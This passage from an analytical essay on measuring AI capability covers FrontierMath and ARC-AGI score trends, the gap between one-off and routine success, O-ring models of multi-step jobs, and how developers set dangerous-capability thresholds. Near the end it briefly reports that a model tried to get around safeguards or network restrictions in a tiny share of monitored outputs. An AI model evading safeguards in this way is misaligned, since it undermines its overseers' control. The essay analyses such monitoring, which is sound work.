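Scores rose quickly over the next eight months. Epoch AI measured Gemini 3 Pro at 38%, and OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro. After the problem set was corrected in June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Date | Single-run score | Problem set |
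|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 29% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 50% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87% | Corrected |

None of the scores on the original set came close to 70%, but Claude Fable 5 easily passed 70% on the corrected set within the projected period. Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7%. The forecast was therefore right for the corrected set, although Epoch AI had based it on scores that included the faulty problems.

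The correction also makes it hard to tell how much the models improved between early 2026 and June. About 57% of the original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had no known errors. A model that solved 87% of those and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 50% on the original set, as GPT-5.4 Pro did. If GPT-5.4 Pro reached its score this way, it already matched Claude Fable 5 on the sound problems, and the jump from 50% to 87% came entirely from the correction. If it also got credit for some faulty problems, it must have solved fewer of the sound ones, and part of the jump was real improvement.

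Testing conditions also changed in November 2025, when Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out. Gemini 3 Pro's score counts ten problems as wrong only because the connection to the model kept failing, so its true score could be up to three points higher.

Epoch AI has not published the split between old and new successes for Tiers 1 to 3. Its list of mathematics research up to September 2026, *AI in math*, includes no follow-up to the October analysis. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 problems, 60 more than GPT-5's 85, but these totals don't show the split. In October, 80 other problems had been solved at least once by some model and 125 had never been solved, so the additional 60 could all have come from either group.

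Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, or about 248 of the 285 private problems in the corrected set. Models had already solved at most 165 of those by October 2025, so at least 83 were new successes. But Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in these tiers, and all 83 could be among them. Some models may have given the right answer in October and been marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

### What happened on Tier 4

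Tier 4 allows a cleaner test because Epoch AI published more detail about which problems each record run solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 by solving 6 of the 48 private problems. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in January 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 a few months later.

For each of these runs, the table separates problems that some model had already solved from those that none had. Epoch AI reports the split for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the other two rows follow from its totals.

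| Record run | Problems with an earlier solution | Solved in this run | Problems without one | Solved in this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 8 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 | 11 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 17 | 30 | 1 |
| **All three** | **39** | **33 (85%)** | **105** | **6 (6%)** |

A single earlier success strongly predicted another. The next record run solved 85% of the problems that some model had solved before and only 6% of the others. This is good evidence for the early-warning argument, though it has limits. The same problems appear in more than one row, so the totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. The record runs were also the best available at the time, and an ordinary run by a cheaper model would have solved fewer problems in both groups. Some of the earlier solutions came from models closely related to the one in the record run. For example,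 a standard version of GPT-5.2 had solved one of the problems before GPT-5.2 Pro did.

Leaked answers don't explain the pattern well. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds from the company.

However, the pooled solve rate was a poor guide to how far scores would rise. After GPT-5 Pro's runs in October, models had together solved nine problems, or 19%. Gemini 3 Pro matched that rate in a single run the following month. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18 problems in a single run, including at least nine that no model had solved by October.

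New problems also accounted for much of the gain between records. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the previous record run by six problems. Every problem in that earlier run already counted as solved, so two of the six came from the 13 older successes and four were new. GPT-5.4 Pro added two more older successes and one new problem. The frontier record therefore rose in roughly equal parts because models became more reliable and because they could solve more problems.

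Later scores confirm that not all the progress came from models solving the same problems more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. Models had solved at most 20 of those by the time of GPT-5.4 Pro's run, and Epoch AI had corrected at most 12. Even if these groups didn't overlap, GPT-6 Astra solved at least eight problems that had needed no correction and that no model had solved before. We can calculate this lower bound only because the benchmark is small and the score nearly perfect, and the true number may be much higher.

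### From the first success to routine success

A stronger model often solves problems that a weaker one solved once, but not necessarily every time. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two Tier 4 runs and eight in total, so it solved only four both times. A problem solved in the first run therefore had about a two in three chance of being solved in the second. One run used the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch AI's own software, which may explain some of the difference.

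Long tasks show the gap between best-case and average results more clearly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version did so in six of ten.

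Events happened in the order the early-warning argument predicts, and they took about a month. But the evidence that the newer version is better is weak. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with any success probability from roughly 26% to 88%, which is well short of nearly always succeeding. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one that people are defending.

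The model of independent steps, in which any mistake ends the attempt, shows why the last part can take longest. To finish all 32 steps, a system needs these error rates:

| Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Highest error rate per step |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.33% |
| 99% | 0.03% |

Raising the success rate from 30% to 60% requires cutting errors by a little more than half. Going from 60% to 90% requires cutting them almost fivefold, and going from 90% to 99%, tenfold. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so these exact figures don't apply to them. But the first complete attempt usually comes while the system still makes many times more errors than a dependable one would.

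Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours, which allows a rough estimate of the delay. If horizons double every four months and the gap stays the same, the chance of success on a 16-hour task would rise from 50% to 80% in about ten months. Rising from 50% to 99% would take more than two and a half years, because the fitted curve puts the 99% horizon at only about four minutes, though that figure is far outside the range METR measured. Both estimates would be too short if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, as it did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

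The delay is therefore much shorter if "routine" means the best available model solves a problem in one run than if it means a system almost never fails. On Tier 4, the best single run exceeded the October pooled solve rate within months. The slower gains in reliability on customer-service and general-assistant tasks fit the longer estimate better.

### The falling cost of a high score

A success can also be rare because it is expensive. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3. Using 1,024 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 87.5%, far above any earlier system. The foundation later estimated that this cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

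| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | About $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The cost of a comparable score fell almost 400-fold in a year, and by 2026 a better score cost less than 1/8,000 as much as the original. In this case, the expensive demonstration accurately predicted what would become cheap.

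Progress was less direct than the table suggests. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview and scored 53% at its medium setting. Customers expecting the December result would have had to wait months for it. ARC-AGI-1 was also a famous test with a fixed format, and developers had strong reasons to train for it. Costs may fall more slowly for work that is harder to practise on and grade.

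### First successes that were not repeated widely

Research mathematics is the closest thing to a counterexample. By January 2026 AI systems had solved several open Erdős problems, which raised hopes that such results would soon be common. That month Epoch AI released *FrontierMath* Open Problems, a trial set of 14 questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the real questions and sometimes gave up after recognising that a question was open. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved none of them either.

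The mathematician Thomas Bloom roughly estimated that by August AI had solved perhaps three to five Erdős problems as significant as those in FrontierMath Erdős (Epoch AI, 2026). But GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, solved only 3% of the benchmark's problems. Despite several early successes, AI was not yet solving such problems routinely.

The score is low partly because every problem in the set was still open in August 2026, which excluded the ones AI had already solved. If the three to five earlier successes had stayed in the set, and GPT-6 Astra had solved them all again, its score would have been between 7% and 10%. Any collection of unsolved problems has this bias. As systems improve, the problems they solve drop out and only the harder ones remain, so the average can stay low while ability rises. Epoch AI also removes solved questions from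 Open Problems, because a later system could look up the published solution.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents a fixed set of open questions as a "denominator" for AI's mathematical achievements, which helps show how often AI succeeds on significant problems.

Mathematicians' reported use of AI suggests faster change. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution. These figures don't measure how often the AI helped or failed. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to mention using AI.

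A first success may also come from something that won't help with the next problem. When Epoch AI released Open Problems, it listed several reasons to discount a solution. A person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might already contain most of the answer, or a company might have found the answer by running a huge computer search. The program that checks answers might accept an unintended one.

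The second of these happened on Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it was useful, but the success is weak evidence that the model could do the mathematics without it. Two other Tier 4 problems, both by the mathematician Jay Pantone, had valid solutions that relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

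Testers can check whether a success depends on a particular source or trick by changing the problem. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. A success that survives such a change is a better sign of what later models will do.

### Per-problem records over successive models

Better data would help answer this question more than further arguments about totals. Researchers would need each model's number of attempts and successes on every problem, with the models in order of release and under the same budget. They could then measure the time between the first success by any model and the first model that solves the problem at least 80% or 95% of the time.

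A claim about a model's success rate needs enough attempts to support it. If a model succeeds 14 times out of 14, we can be 95% confident that its success probability is above 80%. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 95% takes 59 successes in a row. Fourteen attempts at each of 290 problems is 4,060 attempts per model, which is affordable for short questions but very expensive for tasks that run for days.

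The analysis also has to include problems that have not become routine. Suppose ten problems are first solved in January. Five become routine after three months, and the other five still aren't after a year. Averaging only the first five gives a delay of three months, which understates the delay for the whole group. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have standard methods for dealing with it.

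If half of the once-solved problems become routine within a year, this supports the early-warning argument only if far fewer of the unsolved problems do. The Tier 4 record runs suggest a large difference between the two groups, but only for one benchmark and over a few months.

Epoch AI could recover part of this record from runs it already has. After the Tier 4 grading error of January 2026, it regraded the models' old answers. A second problem had a faulty statement, so it reran the stronger models on that one. Doing the same for all 135 corrected problems would show which of the apparent failures of October 2025 were correct answers, and so how many of the later gains were new.

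The record must also give the number of attempts behind each first success, because the measured delay depends on it. Suppose a model family's chance of solving a problem is 0.1% today and rises tenfold every six months. Testers who make 1,000 attempts will probably see a success now, while testers who make ten will probably wait a year, until the chance reaches 10%. The first group will report a delay about a year longer than the second, even though both groups test the same models on the same problem.

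## Which decisions need which measure

The right measure for a decision depends largely on how many successes the job requires. Some jobs fail if any one step fails, while others succeed if one attempt in many does. Suppose one system has a 95% chance of completing each step of a ten-step job, and another has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem but can try it 100 times. If the steps and attempts are independent, the chances of success are

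- 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 for completing all ten steps
- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63 for solving the problem at least once

The two systems are about equally likely to finish their jobs, although one almost always succeeds on a single attempt and the other almost never does.

### Jobs in which every step must succeed

Economists have a well-known model for the first kind of job. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other parts worked. Leaving out capital, a firm's expected output in the model is

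*n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *B* is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake, and each *q* is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. For example, a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5% has a *q* of 0.95.

Because the *q* values multiply, small improvements have large effects. Ten workers at 0.95 produce 60% of the maximum and ten at 0.99 produce 90%, so a four-point rise in average quality raises output by half. Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Pass@k assumes the opposite, that extra attempts can make up for a low success rate.

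An average over the steps can also mislead. A system that succeeds 95% of the time on each of the ten steps has the same average as one that is perfect on nine and succeeds half the time on the tenth, but the first finishes the job about 60% of the time and the second 50%. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this reasoning to jobs in *O-Ring Automation*. They argue that indices which add up each task's exposure to automation overstate how much work people will lose, because the remaining bottlenecks determine what the whole job produces. This result is theoretical and holds only if the tasks depend on each other in this way.

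People can often catch a mistake before doing more work on the product. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants had painted an acceptable figure. If the owner of the ten-step system could spot each failed step and rerun it once, the success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99.75%, and the whole job would succeed 97.5% of the time, with about half an extra step per job on average. If the owner could check only the finished product and redo the whole job once, it would succeed 84% of the time, with an average of four extra steps.

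Checks take time, however, so firms have a reason to make fewer of them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last. Suppose an AI system drafts a report correctly 90% of the time, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each draft. If she has it redo the failures, checking takes an average of 20/0.9, or about 22 minutes. The data analysis before the report takes her 15 minutes by hand. Checking the AI's analysis separately would also take about 22 minutes, so she would rather do the analysis herself. But if the AI does both steps, with a 90% chance of getting each right, and she checks only the report, checking takes an average of 20/0.81, or about 25 minutes. She saves 15 minutes of work and spends less than three more minutes on checking.

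The example assumes that an error in the analysis shows up in the finished report, an assumption that will often be false. If the assumption holds, the firm needs the success rate of the whole chain, because nobody checks the separate steps. The model also predicts that better AI may change little until it is good enough to handle a longer chain, and then change a lot at once. A steadily rising average can therefore be a poor guide to when firms will reorganise their work.

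Demirer and colleagues found that AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, both in business processes that practitioners had documented and in a wider set of occupations, whose tasks they had a language model put in order. The pattern fits the researchers' own model, but firms might also use AI on neighbouring steps simply because those steps are similar.

### Searches that need one good answer

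A rare success is valuable only if someone can recognise it. If a system answers correctly 1% of the time and nobody can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, choosing one of 100 attempts at random still gives a 1% chance of being right.

An imperfect check helps less than it seems to. Suppose one answer in 100 is correct, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would accept on average 0.95 correct ones and 4.95 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in six would be right. To make nine in ten right, the checker would have to accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

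*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind case study, shows how much checking such a search can require. In December 2025 the team tried all 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that Thomas Bloom's online database then listed as open. They used Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that includes an AI checker for its own answers.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
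|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers the AI checker passed as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers people could definitely grade as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, in full or in part | 5 | 0.7% |

The AI checker made the task manageable, but 137 of the 200 answers that people graded were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but mathematically meaningless, sometimes because the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, but more often because the agent had misread an ambiguous term. The checker may also have rejected some good answers, which people would not have seen because they graded only the ones it passed.

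Feng and colleagues put the most effort into finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than into checking the mathematics. Eight of the 13 meaningful answers turned out to have earlier solutions, and the number of new solutions fell from nine to five during this work. If grading each of the 200 answers had taken only an hour, the team would have spent about 15 hours per meaningful answer and 40 per new solution before searching the literature.

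The team's experts judged that none of the five new solutions alone amounted to a research paper, and that the right specialist could easily have solved any of the problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the AI proofs of Erdős problems from January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of the problems turned out to come from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues point out that people who claim AI is speeding up science often count only the successes and leave out the hours spent on wrong answers.

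Proof-checking software, which Adamczewski and Bloom rely on in FrontierMath Erdős, removes most of the work of finding mathematical errors. It can't tell whether the formal statement matches the intended one or whether someone has already proved the result. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, acknowledges that some of its statements are probably mistranslated and therefore easier to settle. It argues that these errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another, so the benchmark can still compare models. Someone who wants to publish a theorem also has to check that the formal statement is the intended one.

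Best-case measures suit cybersecurity better than most fields because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has given access to a computer. The attacker can then discard the failed attempts, unless there are so many that they alert the defenders.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers set thresholds at which a model's abilities require stronger protections. OpenAI and Anthropic describe each ability in words and judge from several kinds of evidence whether a model has it. A threshold could in principle apply instead to a model's best attempt, its average score or the upper end of a confidence interval.

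OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains why GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. "With the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This standard is close to a best-case measure because it concerns what the model can do in a favourable set-up and doesn't name a success rate.

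The published results include both kinds of measure. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI gives these figures:

| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within four attempts | Still unsolved after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 31.3% |

On the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. After four attempts, it had about 39 times as many unsolved tasks. With a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% of them in four attempts, so many of the tasks were probably too hard for it. The four-attempt comparison matters more to someone worried about attackers who can retry.

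Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also gives both measures. On CyScenarioBench, the model averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once on nine of ten long scenarios. If the average gives each scenario equal weight, the model succeeded about two times in three on the nine it could solve. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reported both the number of complete runs of its simulated network attack and the average number of steps.

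Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It meets the upper one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons, from design to deployment. Anthropic uses automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people, outside experts, and trends across several versions of the model from training.

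Anthropic concedes that it's hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it does. This amounts to using the cautious end of an uncertainty range, although the company doesn't calculate one. It concluded that Opus 5 falls short of the upper threshold. The model scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two months earlier, also relies partly on a comparison with the company's most capable model.

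Comparing a model with a stronger one saves a lot of testing, but it can rule out a dangerous ability only if the stronger model is below the threshold. It also relies more on the company's judgement than a numerical rule would. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

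A rule based on a single number would be easier for outsiders to check, but an average would be the wrong number for most dangerous abilities, because attackers who can easily recognise a success can fail many times and still succeed. Developers could instead count one confirmed success as crossing the threshold, and use an upper confidence bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. Anthropic's upper threshold is different because it covers a whole chain of steps, including testing and spreading a weapon, and success on one step is little evidence of success on the rest.

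The search calculation also applies to bad behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safeguards or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored inside the company. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 10,000 outputs would have a 63% chance of including at least one such attempt. A low average can therefore look reassuring even when the model is used often enough for rare events to happen every day.

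### Questions for forecasters

The rule for settling a forecast question determines which measure people are forecasting. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about the best 80% time horizon. That question combines an average measure with a best-case one, because an 80% horizon describes how reliably one model completes tasks, and "best" takes the maximum over models.

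The median, which describes a typical system, can be far below the record. Suppose three developers release models with 80% horizons of one, two and six hours. The median is two hours and the record is six. If horizons double every four months, the median is about six months behind the record. A company planning what its staff will be able to do with an affordable model needs the median, or the horizon of the model it will buy, while a government preparing for the most capable system needs the record.

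The record can also include abilities that few people can use. For example, OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

Measurement error inflates a record, as it does the best score among several versions of a model. Suppose five models all have a true horizon of three hours, and the typical error is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The highest of the five estimates would typically be about 4.8 hours, an apparent lead equal to almost three months of progress. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because the models attempt the same tasks and so partly share their errors. A median would be much less affected.

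The test may also change before the question closes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured with both the first and second versions of its tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a 32-fold rise on the old scale would be a 65-fold rise on the new one. Forecasters who fitted a trend to old results could be far off on a question resolved with new results, even if they were right about the models. Seven models are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but question writers can avoid the problem by specifying the task version.

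Definitions can matter even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt them. The first date is closer to a best case and the second to ordinary practice. Wording may explain part of the 69-year gap, since the report notes that framing alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

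Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should make governments reconsider their plans. One is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, which a single convincing demonstration could establish. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which can be established only by measuring how much of all the research work is automated. They would adjust safety measures in response to new abilities, and measures for workers in response to observed effects such as lost jobs.

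### A portfolio, and the room it leaves

Costa concludes that no single number can replace the current mixture of measures. He set out to forecast AI milestones and audited the public record on 62 models up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a 50% time horizon from METR. Of the 71 quantitative results he examined, 52 came from METR, so those 52 can't independently confirm each other. He chose the models himself, so his figures describe his sample rather than the whole field.

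Costa proposes a portfolio of 16 kinds of measurement, each with a stated role. They include curves of how scores change with the budget, success rates by length of task, tests of dangerous abilities, field experiments and checks of old forecasts against later results. He cites a May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated the model's ability on a difficulty scale, with fixed software and token budgets, and reported the cost. He also wants each dated forecast to include its target, the benchmark version, the exact set-up, the data behind the trend, how far its sources depend on each other and a plan for testing the method on past data.

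The proposal suits the variety of decisions, but reporting more numbers gives developers more room to pick favorable ones. If a developer compares two equally good models on 16 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false significant difference, the chance of at least one such result is 56%. Real measures overlap, which lowers that figure, but the developer can also choose between mean and median or between one attempt and four.

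The choice of measure can change which model scores best. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) re-examined a claim that models using the three-dimensional shape of molecules did better on a drug-discovery test. The advantage disappeared when the paper reported both the mean and the median and scaled each score to the highest possible score.

*GardenBench* (2026) warns that AI companies can publish results only for the benchmarks on which their models do well. Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that developers were known to target and on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of tuning or strategic reporting. The comparison used only nine targeted benchmarks and ten others, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested for inflated scores across many models, which doesn't rule out a developer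 choosing a flattering number for a single announcement.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing one primary metric before the experiment, and reporting a small set of secondary ones whether or not they look good. For AI systems, the primary metric could follow from the decision:

| Decision | Primary measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Let an agent do a chain of steps unsupervised | Success rate on the whole job | Success rate on the weakest step |
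| Search for proofs or new designs | pass@k at a fixed budget | Hours of checking per usable answer |
| Decide whether a model has a dangerous ability | Best confirmed result, or an upper bound if every attempt fails | Number of attempts and set-ups tried |
| Choose a model for everyday work | Average score on similar tasks | Cost, and spread between runs |
| Prepare for the strongest systems | Frontier record | Median of the models in wide use |

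Choosing a measure in advance helps only if the measure is fully defined. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that benchmarks often use the same familiar name, such as "accuracy", for measures that have different judges and combine results differently. If OpenAI had planned to report "the share of tasks solved" on SRE-Bench, it could have published either 88.0% or 99.2%.
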